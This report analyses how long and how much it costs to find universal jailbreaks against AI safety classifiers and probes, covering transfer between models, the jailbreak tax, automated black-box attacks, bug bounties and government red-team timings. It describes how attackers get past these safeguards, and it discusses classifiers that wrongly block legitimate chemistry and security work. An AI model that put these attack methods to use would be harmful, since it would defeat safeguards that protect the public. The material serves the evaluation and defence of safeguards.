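Probes can also fail when the attacker does nothing clever. One probe trained only on short requests missed 88 per cent of the attacks in very long ones. This is mismatched generalisation, the second of Wei and colleagues' causes, but here it occurs in a safeguard instead of a model. The team cut the miss rate to 3 per cent by redesigning the probe and training it on the same short requests.

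### Why a jailbreak for many subjects is harder

A classifier for one subject learns its own boundary rather than relying on the model's general tendency to refuse. Sharma and colleagues found that their classifiers worked best when they started from a model without any safety training. A model that has already learned to avoid harm in general may, for example, treat every discussion of explosives as harmful, while the written lists make finer distinctions.

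If a method that defeats the chemistry classifier fails on the biology classifier, an attacker who wants both subjects has to search for a second method or find one that defeats both classifiers. OpenAI's three categories create the same problem within a subject, because a method that extracts general explanations may still fail on practical instructions.

How much harder this makes the search depends on how separate the boundaries are. Anthropic's later systems use one set of lists for all four kinds of mass-casualty weapon, so a blind spot in that classifier could expose four subjects at once. Even classifiers with separate lists may share a training method, a starting model and software for making variants. In the 2026 correlation results, two classifiers of different sizes with similar training made more similar mistakes than a classifier and a probe did, though that comparison was within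 a single group of subjects. Anthropic's two papers test one set of lists at a time, so they do not measure how often a method that defeats one subject's classifier also defeats another's.

Some weaknesses lie outside the classifiers. One entry in the 2025 bounty, which at first looked like a universal jailbreak, had benefited from a fault in the software around the model that let users see up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged an answer. A fault like this would affect every subject that relied on the same software, even if the developer had carefully separated the lists.

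### Uncovered subjects and false positives

Subjects without a classifier still depend on the model's own refusals, which stopped only 14 per cent of the attempts in the automated test. Newer models do better, at least on subjects the developer has worked on. On OpenAI's set of cyber jailbreaks, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. But OpenAI had given extra training on cyberattacks, so we can infer little from these figures about how well either model resists jailbreaks for fraud or harassment.

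Safeguards could cover more subjects, but each one adds its own false positives. In the 2025 paper, the improved method raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points with the chemical-weapons lists and had a false-positive rate of 1.74 per cent with the lists for four kinds of weapon. The two measures are not identical, but the increase is in the expected direction. If each new subject wrongly blocked a different 0.4 per cent of requests, ten subjects would block 4 per cent. At the 2026 system's rate of 0.05 per cent, ten subjects would block 0.5 per cent. Better classifiers can therefore cover more subjects while wrongly blocking the same share of requests.

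Average block rates over all traffic understate how often a classifier blocks people who work in the subject it guards. In a sample of 1,000 chemistry conversations, the 2025 classifiers blocked a further 3.4 per cent on top of the model's own refusals, about nine times the increase in general traffic. They also blocked 1.5 per cent of the chemistry questions in a standard general-knowledge test, but 26 per cent of those in a test written to be hard for graduates. A research chemist might therefore run into such a classifier every day, though a student would rarely notice it. Larger classifiers made fewer of these mistakes at the same level of robustness, which suggests that the mistakes came partly from the classifiers' limited ability in chemistry. Newer probes still have this problem, and Cunningham and colleagues report that theirs flagged harmless scientific requests more often than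 separate classifiers did.

The number of legitimate requests a classifier wrongly blocks also depends on how many of them resemble forbidden ones. Suppose it blocks 5 per cent of those that do. If they make up one in a thousand of all requests, it wrongly blocks 0.005 per cent of all traffic. If they make up one in twenty, it wrongly blocks 0.25 per cent, fifty times as much. Few people ask detailed questions about restricted chemicals, but programming is one of the main uses of these models, and much ordinary programming involves looking for flaws.

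When Kramár and colleagues set their thresholds, they gave a false alarm on an ordinary request a weight of 50, a missed attack a weight of 5, and a false alarm on a legitimate security question a weight of 2. The high weight on ordinary requests makes sense because real attacks are so rare. If ten requests in a million were attacks, a false-positive rate of 0.7 per cent would produce about 7,000 false alarms while catching at most ten attacks. The low weight on security questions means that people who defend computer networks get blocked much more readily than other users. Anthropic made a similar choice when it put a wide safety margin around cyber requests on Claude Fable 5, and OpenAI expects the safeguards on Astra to interfere with some legitimate work, including defensive security.

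Developers can reduce this inconvenience by setting different limits for different users. When it launched ChatGPT agent, OpenAI was building a programme to give vetted customers in biodefence and the life sciences detailed answers to dual-use questions, while still blocking help with weapons. Such a programme helps some of the specialists whom the classifiers inconvenience most, but it also gives attackers a reason to obtain a trusted account instead of searching for a jailbreak. OpenAI already lists account takeover among the weaknesses that someone seeking a biological weapon might exploit.

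## Experiments on what an attacker needs to know about the model

An attacker without inside access to a hosted model learns little from each attempt, because they typically see only whether a classifier blocked the request, not how close it came to getting through. Some people think this lack of knowledge makes universal jailbreaks hard to find. Whether they are right depends on which kind of knowledge they mean.

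### Four kinds of knowledge

An attacker might want to know about the model's weights and architecture, its safety training, the layout of the safeguards around it, or the harmful subject itself. The weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and the architecture is the way the network combines them. Anyone who has both can measure and alter what happens inside the model as it reads a request, which a customer of a hosted model can't do. In *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, Kirch and colleagues altered the internal activity of small open-weight models and nearly doubled the rate at which the models complied with harmful requests.

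Knowledge of the safety training covers which requests the developer taught the model to refuse, and from what examples. Knowledge of the safeguards' layout includes which classifiers run, what each one reads and what score triggers a block. Knowledge of the subject is the chemistry or programming a person needs to ask the right questions and notice a wrong answer, and it doesn't involve the AI system.

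An ordinary user doesn't have the weights, and knows about the safety training and the layout only from what the developer publishes. Government testers get much more. *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) lists what Anthropic gave AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

| Knowledge | Ordinary user of a hosted model | Government testers working with Anthropic |
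|---|---|---|
| Weights and architecture | None | Use of versions with no safeguards, some or all of them |
| Safety training | Published summaries | Detailed content policy, including specific prohibited requests |
| Layout of the safeguards | Published outlines, and whether a request got through | Design details, known weaknesses and live classifier scores |
| Harmful subject | Depends on the user | National security expertise, and unrestricted answers for comparison |

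Anthropic says this access made the tests more effective. The documents let the teams concentrate on promising areas, and the scores let them refine their attacks. Some of the universal jailbreaks they found were tailored to Anthropic's defences. AISI also says in *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* that its work benefited from non-public tools and details of the safeguards.

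This is a good reason to think that inside knowledge helps, but it doesn't show how much, because the testers were also specialists who had worked on the same systems for about a year, and experience alone would have made them faster. FAR.AI's tests suggest that expertise helps even when nobody tailors the attack to a particular model. A cleaner experiment would have two equally skilled teams attack the same target and give the documents to only one of them.

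### Whether a defence should depend on secrecy

Developers have reason to withhold details of their defences, because an attacker who knows where a boundary lies can concentrate on it. Developers can also publish the details later, but can't make them secret again once they are public.

Security engineers have long distrusted protection that depends on keeping a design secret. In 1883 the Dutch linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy captures a full description of it. Only the key, which users can easily change, should need to be secret. Designs tend to leak through staff, theft or patient study. A public design also gets scrutiny from people who will report its flaws instead of exploiting them.

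The principle fits a classifier only loosely, because the nearest thing a classifier has to a key is its trained weights. An army can change a key in minutes, but a developer needs time to retrain a classifier, and a new classifier trained on the same examples may make the same mistakes. A wrong guess at the key of a good cipher also gives no hint of how close it was, whereas classifiers tend to give similar requests similar scores, so an attacker can learn from many attempts even without seeing the scores.

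Kerckhoffs's principle allows a developer to keep details secret as an extra obstacle, provided that the defence would still work without the secrecy. Cunningham and colleagues at Anthropic published the structure, training method and relative running costs of their classifiers, but not the trained weights. The government testers knew much more than this, so their work roughly tests how well the defences would work if the details leaked. They found several universal jailbreaks, one of which led Anthropic to restructure its safeguards. The versions they tested failed by Kerckhoffs's standard, but so has every other system that AISI has tested.

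### Attacks developed on one model and tried on another

Transfer experiments test how much an attacker needs the target model's weights. If an attack developed on an open-weight model also works on a hosted model, the attacker doesn't need the hosted model's weights.

In *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal* (2024), Meade, Patel and Reddy tested automatically developed attacks on 13 open models and found that they transferred inconsistently, so an attacker could not be confident that an attack developed on one model would work on another. Other researchers had come to believe that such attacks transferred universally, after Zou and colleagues claimed in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023) that attacks developed on open models carried over to closed commercial ones.

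Attacks that use images instead of text seem to transfer even less well. *When Do Universal Image Jailbreaks Transfer Between Vision-Language Models?* reports partial transfer between two models only when they had the same starting point and early training and differed slightly in the data used later, or when they were snapshots of a single model at different stages of training. An outsider is unlikely to have a model that close to a commercial one.

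Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, studied what distinguishes pairs of models where attacks transfer from pairs where they don't. They tested 20 open-weight models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, with 500 million to 70 billion parameters. They applied 33 known jailbreak methods to 313 harmful requests and collected ten answers from each model to each of the 10,329 combinations. An automated judge scored every answer from 0 to 1 according to how harmful and helpful it was. For each pair of models, they used the average of the ten scores to measure an attack's strength on the first model, and the highest of the ten to decide whether it had succeeded on the second.

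To measure how similar two models were, they used 10,000 harmless prompts. For each prompt, they listed the 100 others that a model represents most similarly, and then compared the two models' lists:

m = (prompts on both lists) / (prompts on either list)

If the two lists of 100 prompts share 50, they contain 150 different prompts in total, so m is 50/150, or 1/3. The prompts are harmless so that a model's tendency to refuse doesn't affect the measure.

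Angell and colleagues found that an attack's strength on one model better predicted its success on another when the two models were similar. No highly similar pair showed weak transfer, although some dissimilar pairs showed strong transfer. The relationship between similarity and transfer was stronger among models with at least 14 billion parameters. They measured transfer by how well an attack's strength on the first model ranked its chances of success on the second, relative to other attacks. Such a ranking would help an attacker, but it could be accurate even if few of the attacks worked.

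Something else, such as shared training data, might both make models similar and make attacks transfer between them. To test this, Angell and colleagues made models more similar by training one to imitate another's answers to harmless questions. In one of the three pairs, m rose from 0.28 to 0.42, equivalent to an increase from about 44 shared prompts in each list of 100 to about 59. Transfer increased in all three pairs. This is fairly good evidence that similarity is a cause, though three pairs is a small number.

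If the result holds for commercial models, keeping their weights secret protects them less than one might expect, because attackers can also learn something about how the models work from their harmless answers. Developers would then have another reason to block distillation, which the classifiers on Claude Fable 5 are already meant to do.

None of the experiments included a separate classifier. Angell and colleagues recommend adding one because it sits outside the model and developers can inspect and upgrade it independently. An attack that exploits what two models have in common may not get past a separate classifier. This argument is weaker for the probes in Anthropic's newer design, which read the protected model's internal activity.

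Kirch and colleagues studied transfer between attack methods instead of between models. They report 10,800 attempts from combining 35 methods with 300 harmful requests, although that makes 10,500. They tested five open-weight models with 3 billion to 8 billion parameters. For each model, they trained probes that used its internal activity before it answered to predict whether an attempt would succeed. Half of the attempts in the probes' data succeeded, so guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time.

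When the training data included the same attack methods, the probes were right more than 80 per cent of the time on three models and at least 70 per cent on the other two. The researchers then left each of the ten most successful methods out of the training data in turn and tested the probes on it. Average accuracy was typically below 70 per cent, and the probes often did worse than guessing. They did consistently better only on a Mistral model without safety training.

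These findings are compatible with those of Angell and colleagues. Different attacks can exploit different weaknesses, and similar models can share the same weakness. An attacker who understood one weakness would have a good chance of success on a similar model. But once the developer had repaired it, understanding it might not help the attacker much in finding another weakness.

### How much a jailbreak spoils the answer

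A jailbreak that gets an answer out of a model may also make that answer less accurate. Cunningham and colleagues measured this with GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions, and two jailbreaks of a kind that had got past Anthropic's older classifiers. Claude Opus 4 normally answered 74.2 per cent of the questions correctly, but only 32.3 per cent under one jailbreak and 49 per cent under the other. Guessing among the four options would get about 25 per cent, so the first jailbreak removed about 85 per cent of the model's advantage over guessing, and the second removed about half.

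Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, define the loss as

tax = (B − J) / B

where B is the share of questions that the model gets right when it has no reason to refuse, and J is the share it gets right under the jailbreak, counting only the questions it answers. By a similar calculation, the two jailbreaks on Opus 4 had taxes of about 56 and 34 per cent.

The jailbreak tax is hard to measure on questions about real weapons, because even a human judge needs considerable expertise to tell good instructions from bad ones. Nikolić and colleagues instead made models refuse harmless biology and mathematics questions with known answers, then tried eight jailbreaks. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, they relied on its existing refusals and reworded ordinary math problems to appear to be about crime. A second version, about mythical creatures and other harmless oddities, let them check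 that the unusual wording had not caused the mistakes.

The tax ranged from almost nothing to 92 per cent. One version of Llama 3.1 normally solved about 94 per cent of a set of school mathematics problems, but the worst jailbreak had a tax of 91 per cent, which would leave the model solving about 8 per cent. On Claude, some jailbreaks got an answer more than 99 per cent of the time, but accuracy fell by as much as 26 per cent.

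How often a jailbreak got an answer had no clear relation to how good the answer was. An experiment that counts every reply as a success can therefore make a nearly useless method look strong. Angell and colleagues found that weaker automated judges also overestimated how well attacks transferred, because they often gave credit for answers with no harmful content.

More capable models seem to lose less accuracy when jailbroken. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 28 jailbreaks on five Claude models with five sets of harmless science questions. The jailbreaks reduced accuracy by an average of 33.1 per cent for Claude Haiku 4.5, the weakest model, and 7.7 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6 when allowed to reason at greatest length. The loss was larger on questions that needed reasoning than on those that mainly needed recall. Across the five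 models, it was 21.8 per cent on GPQA Diamond and 12 per cent on a biology test that needed little reasoning.

Nikolić and colleagues had found no such benefit from greater capability. They compared three sizes of Llama 3.1, all from the same generation, and the tax was about as high for the largest as for the smallest. Zhu and colleagues used newer models and mostly different jailbreaks. They also tried ten ways of asking each set of questions and reported the best result, reasoning that an attacker would do the same. A novice might not be able to, because choosing the best way requires knowing which answers are right.

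Zhu and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, conclude that developers should not count on jailbreaks to make a model less useful. This conclusion is more credible because it is inconvenient for a company that sells these models. However, the 7.7 per cent average mainly describes methods that an attacker could no longer use against Anthropic's models, because most of the 28 jailbreaks do not get past the company's current classifiers. The tests also covered only one company's models and used harmless questions in place of dangerous ones. In a preliminary test where the model had to carry out a longer task instead of just answering questions, a selection of the jailbreaks reduced performance by 40 per cent on average.

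Even a small tax can matter to a non-expert, who cannot tell which answers the jailbreak has made wrong. In the earlier example of a project with twenty independent questions, a tax of 7.7 per cent would lower the probability of getting each answer right from 0.9 to 0.83, and the probability of getting all twenty right from about 12 per cent to about 2.4 per cent. An expert who could spot each mistake and ask again would need about 24 questions on average instead of 22. The tax is therefore a much bigger obstacle for people who know little about the subject, who also have the most to gain from the model's help.

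### What automation replaces and what it still costs

In February 2026, AISI's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* reported a fully automated method that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems while seeing only which requests get through. This suggests that an attacker can break a system without understanding it deeply.

| Target | Cost | Requests | Average score of the answers |
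|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers | About $330 | 660,000 | 25.5 per cent, or 68 per cent with basic further prompting |
| OpenAI's input classifier for GPT-5 | About $210 | 800,000 | 75.6 per cent |

The scores come from a checklist of technical details that a useful answer should contain. Anthropic confirmed that the result would have met the standard for a universal jailbreak in its bug bounty. The attack program needs neither the weights nor the classifier's scores, and it replaces much of the trial and error a person would otherwise do. AISI still used a jailbreak found by a person to get past the model's own refusals, though it describes this as much easier than defeating the classifier.

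Almost anyone can afford a few hundred dollars, but this figure leaves out the labour. The method took AISI months to develop, and a researcher at a leading company needed several weeks to reproduce it, even with AISI's help. Anthropic's classifiers are meant to stop less skilled attackers, who would have less time and money and would struggle with the details.

The figure also leaves out the accounts an attacker would need. AISI used accounts that the companies had exempted from bans, and it expects that repeated blocked requests would get an ordinary account banned. If half of the 660,000 requests were blocked and the developer banned each account after 1,000 blocked requests, the attacker would go through 330 accounts. With a limit of 100, the attacker would go through 3,300. AISI therefore recommends looking for suspicious patterns across many requests instead of only making the classifier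 better at judging each one.

The program needs little knowledge of its target when it runs, but this doesn't show that an outsider could have invented the method with so little information. Its designers may have needed a great deal. AISI's team had spent two years breaking the safeguards of leading companies, and had access to details that the public does not. With automation, one expert team can build a tool that many less expert people could use. AISI withheld the code and some of the details to make this less likely. If a working version leaked, an attacker could skip most of the weeks of skilled work and would mainly have to pay for the requests and the accounts.

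In tests by Zhu and colleagues, the automated method got between 23 and 25 of 25 harmful biology requests past Anthropic's latest classifier, depending on which model the classifier was protecting. The method reduced the accuracy of Opus 4.6 by only about 2 per cent, whereas the few other jailbreaks that often got past the classifier reduced the model's accuracy by roughly a tenth to a third. AISI had reported that both companies developed countermeasures to its method. But Zhu and colleagues tested only the classifier, so their results don't show whether monitoring accounts or traffic would have stopped the attack.

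Automation does not give an attacker knowledge of the harmful subject. AISI's staff could tell the method worked because they had a checklist for each question. Someone who could not write such a checklist would have trouble telling a useful jailbreak from one that produced confident but wrong answers, although this matters less if the method rarely makes the model's answers less accurate.

Automation can also help experts. Participants in Anthropic's bounty programme found no universal jailbreak for the cascade of two classifiers that Cunningham and colleagues describe. Experts outside the programme found some, but they needed automated tools and substantial effort.

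## Hours spent in bug bounties and paid red teaming

Companies also measure search time by paying people to attack their systems, either through bug bounties or paid red teaming, in which they hire specialists to find a system's weaknesses. Anthropic has published detailed results from several bounties, while OpenAI has published little more than the terms of its own.

### Anthropic's first bounty

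Sharma and colleagues ran Anthropic's first bounty for universal jailbreaks through HackerOne, a company that organises such programmes. They received 800 applications and invited 405 people, chosen for experience, availability and signs of ethical judgment. The group included university professors, professional red teamers and newcomers. An estimated 183 took an active part, meaning they sent at least 15 requests and the classifiers blocked them at least three times.

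A report could earn up to $15,000, depending on how many of the ten questions its jailbreak got the model to answer. To score the answers, the team wrote a checklist for each question, based on answers from a model without safeguards. An answer passed if it scored at least half the unrestricted answers' average.

The programme was in some ways easier than a real attack. The team told participants how the system was laid out. For most of the programme, participants could also submit a report, learn which of their answers had passed, and try again. A novice attacking the system on their own would get no such feedback.

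None of the 113 reports passed on all ten questions, though nine passed on more than six. Sharma and colleagues also applied a stricter standard that required answers to be about as detailed as the unrestricted model's. No single report met it on more than five questions, and no participant's combined reports met it on more than six. One report looked universal at first, but only because of the software fault described earlier.

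Participants got the model to answer the hardest question in four reports and the easiest in more than 30. A jailbreak counted as universal only if it worked on all ten questions, so one very hard question could disqualify a method that worked on the other nine. A different set of questions might have changed the main result.

The scores are also imprecise. Most of the best reports gained their points by exploiting the scoring instead of defeating the classifiers, and Sharma and colleagues think many high-scoring answers were much less useful than they looked. This makes the safeguards look weaker than they were. The scores may also make the safeguards look stronger than they were, because participants got the full reward for an answer with half the detail and had no reason to push for more.

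The team estimated what the result would mean for a real attacker. Based on the best participant's record, they assumed that each step of a project had a 60 per cent chance of getting a detailed answer and a 40 per cent chance of getting a partial one. In the earlier example of a project with twenty questions, the chance of a detailed answer to every question would be about one in 27,000. As before, treating the steps as independent probably overstates the obstacle, and the calculation also applies to a system that was too strict to sell.

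In February 2025, within weeks of the paper, Anthropic held a public demonstration of its classifiers, and someone found a universal jailbreak, which no one had done in the first bounty. The first bounty's result had poorly predicted how the approach would perform against a new group of people.

### How Anthropic estimated the hours

The team estimated participants' hours in the first bounty from the system's usage logs. It divided the logs into slots of a fixed length and counted a whole slot whenever a participant used the system during it. With five-minute slots, which Anthropic used in a later round, someone who sent one message at 10:01 and another at 10:07 would be credited with ten minutes. This method would omit time spent planning away from the screen and count a program that sent requests all night as a full night of work.

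To correct for such errors, Sharma and colleagues asked active participants how long they had worked. They paid $50 per response and told participants that the payment did not depend on the number of hours they reported. The survey cost almost $3,000, so it must have drawn fewer than 60 responses. The team used the responses to calibrate the logs and estimated 4,720 hours, with a 90 per cent interval from 3,242 to 7,417. The "over 3,000 hours" in the paper's summary therefore reflects the cautious, low end of the range. The team warns that people may have overstated their hours, which would make the estimate too high.

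Total hours are not a reliable estimate of how long it takes to find a universal jailbreak, even if the total is exact. The 183 active participants spent 4,720 hours in all, or about 26 hours each. If one skilled person needs 100 hours to learn a system well enough to break it, 183 people who each give up after 26 hours may all fail. Hours from different people can be pooled only if every hour has the same chance of success, whatever the person has already tried, and this isn't the case here because people attacking a classifier learn as they go.

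### Results for four later systems

Cunningham and colleagues used much the same method, with eight questions instead of ten, to test Anthropic's older design of separate input and output classifiers and the three systems that followed it. They counted a "high-risk vulnerability" whenever an attack got the model to answer more than five of the eight questions with at least half the detail of an unrestricted model. An attack counted as universal if it did this for all eight.

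| System | Model it protected | Queries | Serious weaknesses | Universal jailbreaks in the bounty | Time reported by finders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 695,000 | 13 | 4 | 27 hours on average for the universal ones |
| Exchange classifier | Claude Opus 4 | 226,000 | 2 | 1 | 100 hours for the universal one |
| Cascade of two classifiers | Claude Opus 4 | 569,000 | 5 | None at close to full detail | 33 hours on average for the serious weaknesses |
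| Cascade with probe | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 198,000 | 1 | None | 30 hours for the serious weakness |

The first row is the most informative about the earlier bounty because it records four universal jailbreaks of the same basic design that had survived thousands of hours of attack. One likely reason is that Anthropic had loosened the classifiers to make the system usable. The first version had refused nearly half of ordinary traffic, whereas Anthropic set the later one to refuse about 0.1 per cent of conversations in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. The guarded model, the questions and the rewards had also changed, so we cannot tell how much of the difference came from the looser setting.

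The table makes the cascade of two classifiers look better than it was. Cunningham and colleagues report that no single jailbreak got answers to all eight questions in about as much detail as an unrestricted model would give. For the two systems before it, they counted jailbreaks that got half that detail, but they don't give that number for the cascade. The table also leaves out the universal jailbreaks that experts outside the bounty found for the cascade. Including those, people found universal jailbreaks for three of the four systems.

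For the final system, Cunningham and colleagues estimate 1,736 hours of work and report no universal jailbreak, even when answers needed only half the detail. The one serious weakness must have yielded answers to six or seven of the eight questions. If it yielded seven, it was broad enough to meet FAR.AI's threshold of more than 75 per cent, though FAR.AI judges answers differently.

Anthropic changed the rules before it tested the last two systems. It replaced four of the eight questions and gave participants the old ones, along with their scoring checklists, to practise on. It raised the top reward to $35,000, paid more for universal jailbreaks and less for narrower attacks, and added a bonus for especially detailed answers. These changes should have helped people find universal jailbreaks, which makes the final system's result more impressive. But the new questions may have differed in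 difficulty from the old ones, and the paper does not measure this.

The protected model also changed, from Claude Sonnet 3.7 to Opus 4 and then Sonnet 4.5. Cunningham and colleagues argue that the change from Sonnet 3.7 to Opus 4 matters little, because the classifiers provide most of the protection. Refusal training stopped few of the replayed attacks in the 2025 paper, which supports their argument. The argument is less certain for the final system, because its probe reads the internal activity of the model it protects.

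### How much small counts can show

Cunningham and colleagues use the number of serious weaknesses per query as their main measure, because some systems received more attention than others. The calculation leaves out anyone who had 5 per cent or fewer of their requests refused, since some people may have joined for free access to the model. This filter is sensible, but it could also leave out the queries of an attacker skilled enough to avoid most refusals.

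The rate fell from about 1.9 serious weaknesses per 100,000 queries in the older design to about 0.5 in the final system, but the second figure is based on a single weakness. The final system received about 22 per cent of all queries, so if the two systems were equally weak, each of the 14 weaknesses would have had about a 22 per cent chance of turning up there. The chance of at most one doing so would be about 15 per cent. The evidence of improvement is weaker still for universal jailbreaks. On the same assumption, all four would have turned up in the older design about 37 per cent of the time.

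Combined, the three newer systems had 8 serious weaknesses in 993,000 queries, against 13 in 695,000 for the older design. If all the systems were equally weak, a difference at least this large in favour of the newer ones would arise by chance only about 4 or 5 per cent of the time. The bounties are therefore moderate evidence that the exchange classifier and its successors were harder to break than the older design, but much weaker evidence that the final system was better than the two before it.

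These calculations assume that people found the weaknesses independently. If one good participant found several, or several people worked from the same published idea, the counts are less informative than they look.

The times in the table are also limited because they come only from people who succeeded. If ten people each work for 30 hours and one of them finds a jailbreak, the reported search time is 30 hours, but the group has worked 300. The number of queries gives a rough idea of how large this effect could be. Participants sent the final system about 114 requests an hour. At that pace, the 695,000 queries to the older design would represent about 6,100 hours of work, or roughly 1,500 hours for each universal jailbreak, whereas the people who found them reported an average of 27 hours.

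The larger figure is a rough guide to how much work a company has to pay for before a mixed group finds something. The smaller one is closer to what a capable attacker would need, and developers should worry more about that attacker than about the average participant. It is less reliable, though, because it comes from only four finders, who reported their own times.

### What it means when a bounty finds nothing

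A bounty that ends without a universal jailbreak gives only a lower limit on the average search time. If every hour of work had the same small chance of success, 1,736 hours without a success would give 95 per cent confidence that a search takes at least 580 hours on average, about a third of the total. The same calculation gives about 1,600 hours for the first bounty, or about 1,100 if we use the lower end of Anthropic's estimate. The true average could be just above these limits or a hundred times higher, because a bounty could end without a success in either case.

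The limits apply only to people like those who took part. Anthropic paid $95,000 in the first bounty, including survey payments, or about $20 per estimated hour of work. Experienced security specialists can usually earn much more. Some people enter bounties out of interest or for their reputation, but others will have had better-paid work to do. Someone who already has a working jailbreak may also prefer to keep it to themselves.

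Two attacks from outside the bounty show how large the gap can be: the experts' break of the two-classifier cascade and AISI's automated attack. In both cases, people with better tools or more experience found what a large group of bounty participants had missed.

The participants worked under easier conditions than a real attacker would. They had test questions and feedback, and they could keep trying after the classifiers blocked them, while an ordinary customer who did the same might lose their account. But bounty participants may be less skilled than the most dangerous attackers, and nobody has measured which difference matters more.

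### OpenAI's bounties

OpenAI has run bounties for universal jailbreaks in biology since July 2025. Their terms have changed as new models have come out.

| Testing or applications opened | Model | Challenge | Top reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | ChatGPT agent | Ten questions on biology and chemistry | $25,000 |
| September 2025 | GPT-5 | Ten questions on biology and chemistry | $25,000 |
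| April 2026 | GPT-5.5, in the Codex desktop app only | Five questions on biology | $25,000 |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 and later models | A set biology challenge | $50,000 |

OpenAI's *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025) required a single prompt that would get answers to all ten questions, starting from a new conversation. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 bio bug bounty* (2025) added that the attack must not trigger moderation. This is stricter than Anthropic's rule about detail alone, because an attack that gets an answer but alerts the company would not count. It is also closer to what a real attacker needs, since an alert could lead to a ban.

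Both of the 2025 bounties also offered $10,000 to the first team that answered all ten questions with several different prompts. Together, those prompts could be as useful as a universal jailbreak to someone who wanted those ten answers. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) does not include this prize, but it allows smaller awards for partial success.

They also cut the number of questions to five, which makes it easier for an unreliable method to qualify. The method in the earlier example, with an independent 80 per cent chance on each question, would have a 33 per cent chance of answering all of them, up from 11 per cent. OpenAI may have made the individual questions harder, but it has not published them. A win on the 2026 test may not mean the same as a win on the 2025 tests.

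In July 2026, OpenAI (2026) turned the bounty into an ongoing private programme and doubled the top reward for GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6. Testing on GPT-5.5 ended later that month. OpenAI might have raised the reward because nobody had claimed the smaller one, or because it wanted more reports of a kind it was already receiving.

An outsider cannot tell which, because OpenAI does not appear to have published results from any of these bounties. It selects participants by application or invitation and requires them to sign a non-disclosure agreement. The agreements for the earlier rounds cover every prompt, answer and finding. OpenAI could publish the number of participants, their hours and whether anyone won without revealing working attacks or dangerous answers, which it has good reason to keep secret. Until it does, outsiders can learn from the bounties how much OpenAI is willing to pay for a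 universal jailbreak, but almost nothing about how long it takes to find one.

### OpenAI's paid testers

OpenAI publishes some results from the experts it hires. Its *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports that, before release, persistent expert red teamers could get past the model's own refusals in biology. A separate classifier detected the most serious of these jailbreaks, and the final version of the safeguards blocked all the high-severity ones that OpenAI had verified. The card reports the same outcome for a similar exercise on cyberattacks.

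This is evidence that the repairs worked against attacks OpenAI already knew about, but much weaker evidence about new attacks, because OpenAI had used the results to adjust the safeguards. On the same model, AISI found a universal jailbreak for cyberattacks in six hours, although OpenAI changed the safeguards afterwards.

For the next model, GPT-5.6, OpenAI relied heavily on automated red teaming and improved the safeguards' coverage of the universal jailbreaks that it found.

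The tests of GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, were more extensive. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes four private firms testing the model with both human experts and automated methods. The firms had tested OpenAI's systems before, and an interface showed them which stage of the safeguards had blocked an attempt. None found a jailbreak that met OpenAI's severity criteria.

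Those criteria are demanding. A jailbreak has to unlock behaviour that OpenAI's policies forbid, and OpenAI then measures how much of the model's ability survives. For cyberattack, OpenAI tests whether the jailbroken model can still turn known software flaws into working attacks. The test guards against counting methods that produce useless answers, which is a real problem because the jailbreak tax can be large. But a method could fail the criteria and still give an attacker some help, so "none" here does not mean that the firms got no help from the model.

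OpenAI's own automated search found new jailbreaks that got the model to help develop attacks on software, and the company says it has since put countermeasures in place. The search had access to the safeguard policies and to the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers, and outsiders can see neither. One part of this work used the equivalent of running a single A100, a type of AI chip, for about 200,000 hours, or nearly 23 years. That figure includes only the model under attack, not the models that devised the attacks.

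OpenAI accepts that some universal jailbreaks probably exist for any model of this kind, and aims to make finding them take considerable time and effort. To judge whether it has succeeded with Astra, an outsider would need to know how long the four firms spent looking. The system card does not give their hours, so although they found no qualifying jailbreak, readers cannot infer even a minimum search time, as they can from Anthropic's bounties.

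## Time and money in independent tests

OpenAI did not say how long outside firms spent attacking Astra, but AISI publishes how long its experts needed to break some systems. FAR.AI measures the cost in dollars. Both are outsiders, so they have less reason than a developer to make a defence look strong. Their results can seem to contradict each other, most clearly for GPT-5.6 Sol, which AISI broke repeatedly and FAR.AI could not break.

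### How long AISI's experts took

In its best-known comparison, AISI attacked two leading systems released six months apart and asked both for help with biological misuse. An expert needed 10 minutes to find and apply an already public weakness in the earlier system. Breaking the later system took the expert over 7 hours, about 40 times as long, and required developing a new universal jailbreak.

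AISI does not name the systems, and they may come from different companies, so the comparison may not show how one product changed. The testers also used a publicly known weakness to break the earlier system, but had to invent a new jailbreak for the later one. The 10 minutes exclude the time someone else spent discovering the public weakness. An attacker would face the same difference in practice, but the comparison probably exaggerates how much harder the later system was to break from scratch. If the new jailbreak had leaked and the developer had not blocked it, breaking the later system would have taken minutes too.

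Davies, who leads AISI's red team, gave more comparisons in his talk in December 2025.

| What differed | Easier case | Harder case | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject, on one model | 10 minutes for other harmful requests | About 5 hours for biological misuse | 30 |
| Company, among recent models | About 30 minutes | About 5 hours | 10 |
| Access to the model | Open-weight | Hosted | About 15 |

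Davies calls time a rough measure and says his team is working on better ones. Each figure appears to come from one or two models, so luck could have changed it a good deal. The attackers also improve with practice. Davies says his team has developed more sophisticated attacks each time the defenders have made progress, so a new model that takes the team as long as an old one did is probably harder to break. AISI expects a novice to need far longer than its experts, but it has not published a measurement of this.

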